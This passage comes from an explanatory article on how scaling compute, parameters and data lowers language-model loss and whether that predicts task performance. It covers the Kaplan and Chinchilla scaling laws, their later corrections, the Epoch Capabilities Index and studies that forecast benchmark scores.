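# Does Scaling Neural Networks Reliably Produce New Capabilities, and What Do Better Algorithms Add?

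## What do scaling, derived capability and algorithmic advance mean?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on data. A large language model is a neural network that works with text. Scaling a model means giving it more parameters or more training data, usually both, and therefore using more computation to train it. Between 2020 and 2026, developers scaled language models by several orders of magnitude, and the models went from writing passable paragraphs to proving theorems and rewriting large programs. Methods and data also improved, so scaling doesn't explain all of the progress. Separating these contributions requires defining some terms.

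### How developers train a language model

Developers first split text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. The model reads a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how the model is trained to do this. Its parameters start at random values, so its first predictions are useless. It then predicts each token in real text from the ones before it. A formula called the loss scores how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually followed, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each parameter to make that text more probable. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis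 Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) gives the example of "the cat jumped on the", where the model uses these words to predict the next one.

This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues text. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says reinforcement learning teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*,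 says pretraining equips the model with knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. These accounts do not quite agree, since teaching a model an ability is more than giving it access to something it already has.

### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the average, over the tokens of a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token:

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

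Here T is the number of tokens predicted, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens. Lower values of this quantity are better. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
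|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The last column adds up to 5.99, and dividing by three gives a loss of about 2.00. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 7.4. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely words. If more training raised the probability of "chocolate" to 0.20 and changed nothing else, the loss would fall to 1.54 and the perplexity to 4.6. No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because it would have to give every correct token a probability of 1, and people do not write that predictably.

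The first loss is 2.9 bits per token in base-2 logarithms. Greene shows that anyone who has the same model can encode a long text in very nearly that many bits per token and recover it without error, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) accordingly treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent terms. He argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training such a predictor on a very large corpus.

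Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, because a model can lower its loss on training text by memorising it. Comparing losses between developers is still difficult because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the number changes with the dataset and with the tokenizer, the program that splits the text into pieces. If the pieces are longer, the model makes fewer predictions, but each one is harder. Pretraining loss also describes only the base model and, as Kaplan notes, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

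### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the usual kinds of language model a simple approximation works well:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds another 4.

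GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) puts the training run at 3,640 petaflop/s-days in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, so the total is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, almost the same as the formula's result.

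The approximation omits part of the computation needed to process very long passages, as well as post-training and the computation a finished model uses to answer. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N must be the number of active parameters. Under the formula, a developer can use the same amount of computation in many ways, such as training a large model on little text or a small one on a lot.

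### Derived capabilities

A derived capability is an ability that a model gains from training on a different objective. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the classic case, only to predict the next token in internet text. Yet, as Gwern recounts, once a user put some examples in the prompt, it could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test.

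Whether an ability counts as derived depends on the training objective. When a developer applies reinforcement learning to mathematics problems, solving such problems becomes part of the objective, and only the abilities that carry over to other work, such as physics or legal argument, are derived. A high mathematics score therefore reflects a derived ability in a base model but a directly trained one in a model post-trained on mathematics.

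Gwern explains why learning to predict text could produce other abilities by describing what a model learns during training. It first learns how often each letter occurs, which reduces its loss, or prediction error, from 8 bits per character to around 5. It then learns spelling, which words tend to occur together, and some grammar, which brings the loss down to perhaps 2 bits. After that, even large gains in ability lower the loss only slightly. Gwern gives the example of a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. Always choosing the right pronoun instead of guessing would lower the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any human reader would notice a wrong pronoun. If this account is right, a small fall in loss can reflect a large gain in ability, but we can't tell from the loss alone which ability improved.

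### Three kinds of algorithmic advance

An algorithmic advance is an improvement in the design of the network or the training procedure. Researchers in this field commonly use the term more broadly, to include improvements in the choice of data. Such advances can have three different effects.

Many algorithmic advances let models reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, defines algorithmic improvement as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given level of capability. By that definition, an advance that halves the compute needed is equivalent to doubling the compute available. Ho and colleagues add that the saving may depend on scale, so a method might save more at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they did not have the data to test this.

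Other advances let developers use compute that they could not use before. Recurrent networks, the main design for language before the Transformer arrived in 2017, process a passage one token after another, so a developer with ten thousand chips struggles to use them all on one model. A Transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage at once. Gwern suspects that recurrent networks would eventually have shown the same abilities and regards the Transformer as mostly a gain in efficiency, but also notes that large recurrent networks cost much more to train and are much harder to spread across machines. A design that is easier to spread across machines makes larger training runs practical, even if it saves no operations per token.

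Other advances make an ability possible in the first place. An n-gram model, an old technique, predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, say four, by counting what followed them in a corpus. Gwern notes that such models cannot reliably balance brackets or quotation marks. If a bracket opened twenty words ago, it lies outside the model's input, and a larger corpus or faster computer would not change that. A network that reads the whole passage can learn to balance them.

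Even in this example, the distinction is not sharp. The n-gram window could be widened to twenty words, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of that length, and no corpus could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Whether the better network "saved compute" or "made the ability possible" therefore depends on whether it is compared with unlimited compute or with the compute that somebody will actually have. A thousandfold reduction in compute is only a saving for a developer who had enough compute for the old method, while for everyone else it puts a new ability within reach. A claim that an algorithm made an ability possible is hard to assess until it is clear which comparison is meant.

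### The weak and the strong scaling hypothesis

"Scaling works" can also mean two things. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, writing as philosophers of science, call them the weak and strong scaling hypotheses. The weak hypothesis is that loss on held-out text falls as a power law of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. Researchers fit such curves, known as scaling laws, to series of training runs. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the loss falls.

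Gwern's essay is an early and unusually bold statement of the strong view. Gwern argues that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally", because sophisticated behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks and so much data. The essay also uses the phrase "weak scaling hypothesis", but for a different idea, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, that researchers must invent the right algorithms one by one and can then scale each of them.

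Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that the weak hypothesis is falsifiable but uninteresting. A flattening loss curve would refute it, but few people would care about the curve if it had no connection with what models can do. The strong hypothesis matters more, but they judge it unfalsifiable as it stands, because a theory that predicts only that some ability will appear at some point rules nothing out. Gwern comes close to conceding this. Gwern answers "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and gives no better answer about what the next drop in loss would bring.

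The criticism is fair to the hypothesis as the two philosophers word it, because their wording includes unpredictability. But the strong view doesn't require new capabilities to be unpredictable. Before a training run, someone can predict the score a model will reach on a particular task with a given amount of compute, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for something similar when they urge AI researchers to register their hypotheses in advance.

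Their other objection is harder to answer. Intelligence tests work on people partly because results on many different reasoning tasks correlate, which suggests that the tasks measure something in common. In 2024, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubted that anyone had shown the same for language models. Ho and colleagues have since partly answered them by giving each model a single capability number and using it to predict the model's benchmark scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation between models. So models' scores on different benchmarks do correlate, but this doesn't show what the common factor is or whether it resembles anything in human psychology.

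### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way to mark them, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only over a limited range of ability. GPT-2 and the much weaker model before it would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so their scores would not show which is better. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes a trade-off in test design. If all the questions are equally hard, the test is very sensitive to differences between models near that level, but not elsewhere. Varying the difficulty widely extends the range but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisy.

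The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around the limited range by joining many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI, into one scale. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. When capability equals difficulty the expected score is 50%. The slope governs how fast the score climbs around that point, as two benchmarks of equal difficulty (D = 145.4) in Epoch AI's own worked example show:

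| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A statistical fit estimates every C, D and α at once from the scores alone, without using release dates or compute. It can put benchmarks on a common scale because some models were tested on more than one of them. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the fit rates the second as harder. It can then place a model on the common scale even if that model was tested only on the harder benchmark.

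Researchers have to choose the capability scale's zero point and step size, because the scores don't determine them. The formula predicts the same scores if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved, or if 100 is added to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues tied their scale to a benchmark called WinoGrande, and GPT-5 came out at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

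The logistic curve is also a choice, and it matters more. If the upper end of the scale were stretched and all the curves adjusted to match, the fit would be just as good, but steps that used to be equal no longer would be. Epoch AI says that in theory a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but cautions that other quantities need not be linear in ECI. One such quantity is the time horizon, with which the evaluation group METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress can look linear in ECI and exponential in time horizon.

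A single index score also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. The index scores models as users get them, after post-training, so it can change while pretraining loss stays the same. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

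## How predictably does prediction error fall as training grows?

The curves behind the weak scaling hypothesis fit well within the range of the experiments that produced them. But developers want to predict the loss of runs a hundred or ten thousand times larger than any they have made, and curves that nearly match on small runs can diverge widely at that scale.

### The experiments behind the scaling laws

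In an early and unusually broad study at Baidu, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each dataset into subsets, each roughly twice as large as the one before and together spanning two to three orders of magnitude, and looked for the best model size for each subset. The work took about 50 years of GPU time.

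Error fell as a power law in all four fields, but at very different rates. The exponents imply that ten times the data cuts an image classifier's loss by about 55% but a word-level language model's by only 14%. The power law did not hold with very little data. Image classifiers trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per class did little better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues also expected error to reach a floor where more data would stop helping, though none of their real tasks got that far. Better designs lowered the error curve without making it steeper, which would mean that a good algorithm has the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later found an exception in the move from recurrent networks to Transformers, which they reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

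At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned to Transformers and added model size and compute to the variables. (The first author is the Kaplan now at Anthropic.) Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as the other two were not holding it back. The shape of the network hardly mattered. For compute spent as efficiently as possible, they found

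L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Loss scales with compute to the power −0.050, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by about 11% (10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.891). Halving the loss would require 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

The trend could not hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues used their own equations to calculate where it had to fail. Beyond about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, their compute law predicted a lower loss than their data law allowed for the amount of text involved. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, announced four months later, used about a third of that compute.

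The formula that most researchers now use comes from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens to find out how best to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text.

### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss as a sum of three terms:

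L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from approximating that predictor with only N parameters. The data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on only D tokens. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from the finished runs.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated these constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' data and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and b = 0.3658. Chinchilla, the model DeepMind trained to test its results, has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 482.01 divided by (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478, or about 5,915, which gives 0.081. Its data term is 2,085.43 divided by (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658, or about 27,740, which gives 0.075. The same calculation for Gopher, an earlier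 DeepMind model trained with about the same compute, gives a different balance:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

The language model Gopher was large enough but was trained on too little text. Shrinking it to a quarter of the size raises its prediction error by 0.031, but using the saved compute to train on more text lowers the error by 0.057.

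By this fit, 92% of Chinchilla's loss is irreducible, so no amount of scaling on the same kind of text could lower it by more than 8%. If a developer splits compute optimally between model size and training data, the reducible part falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)), here C^(−0.178). Ten times Chinchilla's compute would then remove about a third of the reducible part, or 0.05, which is less than 3% of the whole loss. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, which has no floor, the same increase would cut the loss by 11%. The datasets and tokenizers differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gap comes from the floor. The floor, E, is itself an extrapolation, and Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, more than half of the 0.05 reduction from ten times the compute.

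### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed about model size

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. For a thousand times the compute, that means a model 155 times larger trained on only 6.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, which means roughly 32 times each for the same increase in compute. The field had followed the earlier advice. GPT-3, Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia were all trained on 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer, despite their very different sizes.

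Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also varied model size within each of nine fixed compute budgets, which produced a valley-shaped loss curve with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted the formula above. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. They tested the result directly with Chinchilla, which had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of texts. They caution that some test text may have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set, and they had only this one pair of models at large scale.

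Several flaws in the 2020 experiments made the need for text seem to grow more slowly with compute than it does. Hoffmann and colleagues point to the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually until training ends, but Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models and read off losses partway through. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was worse than a properly finished short run would have reached. Short runs therefore looked less useful than they were, and small compute budgets seemed to need more text than they did, which made the increase in text needed for larger budgets look smaller. Most of the 2020 models were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

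*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to another problem, caused by small models. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters. In one of the smallest 2020 models, with two layers and a width of 128, the vocabulary table has about 16 times as many parameters as the rest of the network. In the largest model, it adds only about 5%. The count without embeddings therefore grows much faster than the true total across the small models, which makes the best model size appear to grow faster too. Gundlach and colleagues also point to the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises. It had the same length for every model and took up too much of the short runs.

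The 2022 analysis had a mistake of its own. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the published formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods agreed with that ratio. They recovered 240 data points from the colours of dots in one of the paper's charts and refitted the formula. The published constants fitted those points badly, for two reasons. The original researchers confirmed that the fitting program had averaged errors where it should have summed them, which made it stop before reaching the best values. The paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

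The corrected formula still gives about 20 tokens per parameter, as recommended in 2022. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays nearly constant with scale only if the exponents a and b are nearly equal, which they are in the corrected fit but were not in the published one.

Getting the ratio slightly wrong wastes little compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A developer who expects many users may therefore train a smaller model for longer, because it will be cheaper to run. The error in the 2020 advice mattered because it grew with scale, though Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten over much of the range in use.

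### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The best-known forecast is for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve to the losses of models trained by the same method with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve expressed loss as a constant floor plus a power of compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve, without any partial results from the run, to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The final loss fell on the curve. OpenAI called the accuracy high but published neither a percentage error nor the curve's constants, so outsiders cannot tell how close the forecast was or repeat it. They also do not know how many similar forecasts failed at other laboratories.

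Li and Maddison (2026) got less favourable results in a public test, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to small models and checked its predictions on larger ones, up to 2 billion parameters. The predictions were good up to about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, but got worse quickly from 100 times onwards. In the main experiment, where the compute gap was about a thousandfold, the formula's error on the large runs was 11 times its error on the runs used to fit it. When Li and Maddison fitted the formula to all of DeepMind's own data, it matched well, but when they left out the largest runs, it predicted those runs poorly.

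Their alternative treats training as a noisy descent into a bowl-shaped valley and includes batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. It fit the small runs less closely than the Chinchilla formula did, but its error hardly grew at a thousand times the compute. So the poor predictions beyond a hundredfold increase in compute are at least partly due to the Chinchilla formula, and loss may be more predictable than that formula suggests. This also makes OpenAI's result easier to believe. OpenAI had to predict only one number for a recipe it had already chosen, whereas Li and Maddison predicted the loss for many combinations of model size and data. But their models were tiny by commercial standards, and nobody has published the same comparison at the scale of GPT-4.

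### What a loss forecast assumes

A forecast also depends on tuning the small runs well, because poor settings can make a regular relation look irregular. Hestness and colleagues saw their curves bend away from the power law on the largest datasets, and closed much of the gap by choosing better batch sizes and learning rates. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning is enough by fitting scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and testing them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 16 they could not estimate one reliably, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

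Lourie and colleagues found that the way of counting parameters made little difference to whether a scaling law appeared. This fits poorly with the explanation that the 2020 error came from how embedding parameters were counted, but doesn't refute it, since a law can fit the losses well and still lead to a poor division of compute.

Even with good tuning, forecasts far beyond the data were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of runs. The laws agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, because each sample gave a very different estimate of the irreducible loss. In one case, assumptions about this loss changed which of two Transformer designs was predicted to do better. One design applies normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, before each layer's main computation, and the other applies it afterwards. Normalising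 first was predicted to stay ahead if both designs had to share the same irreducible loss, but if each could have its own, normalising afterwards was predicted to do better eventually, at scales nobody had tested. An algorithm's advantage at large scale can therefore depend on the irreducible loss, which is hard to estimate from small runs.

The kind of text must stay the same too, although changing only the test text does limited harm. Kaplan and colleagues trained on web pages and found that loss on books and Wikipedia was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in parallel. Changing the training text alters the constants, so if a developer improves the training data after the small runs, the large run no longer follows the curve fitted to them. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for Gopher's budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave a best model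 size of 40 billion parameters on DeepMind's own text collection, while their valley method gave 73 billion on C4, a public web dataset. Part of that difference comes from the faulty fit, but Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text.

Finally, the formula assumes that D counts fresh tokens. The runs that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted all made less than one pass through their data. When Kaplan and colleagues held the dataset fixed and enlarged the model, loss stopped improving and the models began to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text that did not carry over to new text. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid this. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, and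 that the value of further passes falls towards zero. This limit matters because the need for data grows quickly with model size. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, about 150 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. A developer without enough new text has to count repeated tokens as worth less than new ones, or the predicted loss will be too low.

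### What a loss forecast leaves out

A forecast of loss does not predict how well a model will do on any particular task. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020 by comparing loss to the economy, whose smooth overall growth does not reveal the particular technologies behind it. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that average loss can follow a smooth curve while scores on individual tasks rise, level off or fall.

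The formula correctly ranks Chinchilla ahead of Gopher, by 0.03 in loss. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and did better in 51 subjects. It did worse in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios, and no one could have predicted those four from N, D and the five constants.

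## Does lower prediction error bring better results on particular tasks?

Lower prediction error usually brings better results on particular tasks, but how reliably depends on the task, the text the models learned from and how researchers calculate the score. Researchers usually test this by training a series of models of increasing size and checking whether the small models' task scores predict those of the large ones. Some have forecast benchmark scores to within two or three percentage points this way. Others looked at a wider range of tasks and found a regular trend in fewer than half.

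### Forecasting a score in two steps

Many forecasts first predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text, then convert that loss into accuracy. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this method on two models from the openly released OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. They based the forecasts on 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which together took less than 1% of the two large models' compute.

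The loss they predicted was specific to each task. HellaSwag, for example, is a benchmark of everyday situations with four possible continuations. One question describes a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the right continuation is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. Bhagia and colleagues took the negative log probability that a model gives to this text and divided it by the text's length in bytes. They called the result the task loss and fitted it with the same three-term formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for ordinary loss. An S-shaped curve then converts task loss L into accuracy:

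accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here b is roughly the score from guessing, b + a is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k sets the steepness. Suppose that guessing gives 25%, the highest score is 100%, L₀ is 1.0 and k is −10 (all invented numbers):

| Task loss | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26% | 34% | 63% | 91% | 99% |

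Lowering the loss from 1.4 to 1.2 raises predicted accuracy by 8 points, while lowering it from 1.2 to 1.0 raises it by 29. Errors in the predicted loss therefore affect predicted accuracy most in the middle of the curve. With these numbers, predicting a loss 0.05 too high lowers predicted accuracy by about 9 points at a loss of 1.0, but by less than 1 point at 1.4.

Bhagia and colleagues predicted both models' accuracy to within 2 points on four benchmarks: HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA (physical common sense) and Social IQa (social situations). The average error across all eight benchmarks was about 4 points. Their forecasts were poor for ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions, where they overestimated the loss and therefore underestimated the accuracy. On ARC-Challenge the error was about 17% of the actual score.

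Forecasts tended to be worse for benchmarks whose task loss fluctuated more over the last ten checkpoints (saved versions) of a small, 1.3-billion-parameter model, with a correlation of 0.82. Bhagia and colleagues had already left out two benchmarks, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because the results were too noisy, so their average error describes tasks they chose partly for being predictable.

The format of the questions matters too. Bhagia and colleagues had the models score each answer's text separately and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. In the usual exam format, a model is given all the answers together and has to pick the right letter, which models cannot do until they have several billion parameters. All 16 small models would have been guessing in that format, so their scores would have been useless for a forecast.

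### Forecasting a score directly from compute

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and fitted accuracy to training compute. They made 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. Their formula is

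−ln Q = A / C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. If guessing gets 25% of answers right, for example, an accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.6.

The formula produces an S-shaped curve by itself. Suppose that α is 0.301, so that ten times the compute halves −ln Q. Halving −ln Q is the same as taking the square root of Q, which gives:

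| Compute, relative to a model with Q = 50% | 1/1,000 | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.4% | 6% | 25% | 50% | 71% | 84% |

On benchmarks such as ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, progress sped up before it slowed down. This does not match a power law for accuracy itself, which would give the fastest gains at the start.

To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, all with 20 tokens per parameter. They left out scores less than 5 points above guessing, because these were too noisy. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute:

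| Benchmark | Content | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | science questions | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 0.7 |
| HumanEval | short programs | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | everyday situations | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics problems | 5.6 |
| All twelve | | 2.0 |

A more flexible formula, which lets the trend bend once, fitted the small runs more closely but predicted the large ones slightly worse, with an average error of 2.5 points. A small error in points can still be large relative to the score. On LBPP, a harder programming benchmark, the forecasts were off by only 1.5 points, but this was 13% of the models' score.

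Krajewski and colleagues also extended the formula in two ways. The first version treats model size and data separately, so it can handle small models trained on unusually large amounts of text. Its average error was 1.8 points on runs with more compute or more tokens per parameter than any used to fit it. The second predicts how often at least one of several attempts at a HumanEval problem succeeds, and was off by 2.8 points.

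It is unsettled whether forecasting accuracy directly works better than predicting loss first and converting it to accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues tried two versions of the two-step method on their own runs and got average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, against 1.5 for the direct formula. They argue that errors in the predicted loss grow when the S-curve converts loss to accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with errors above 30 points when they skipped the loss. But they were also extrapolating much further, to models with about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest small run, compared with at most 6.7 times for Krajewski and colleagues. The two-step method was about as accurate in Bhagia and colleagues' longer extrapolation as in Krajewski and colleagues' shorter one, so the details of the fit probably matter more than the number of steps. The direct method has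 a practical advantage for programming and mathematics, where there is no fixed list of answers and it isn't obvious which loss to use.

Both distances are far shorter than the one in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. The direct formula also holds only for a fixed mixture of training text. Krajewski and colleagues' main mixture was 75% web pages, 15% program code and 10% mathematical reasoning. When they trained a second series on C4, which contains only web pages, scores on eight benchmarks again followed the formula. But scores on programming and mathematics, which the models did not learn from this text, stayed at the level of guessing across the range of scales tested.

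### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

A model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They traced how scores are calculated from probabilities to show how this dependence weakens the link between scores and compute.

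The calculation starts with the log probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. Raising e to that power gives the probability. The tester then works out the right answer's share of the combined probability of the listed answers. Finally, the model gets a mark if the right answer has the largest share. At each stage, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely the result for each question correlated with training compute across a family of models.

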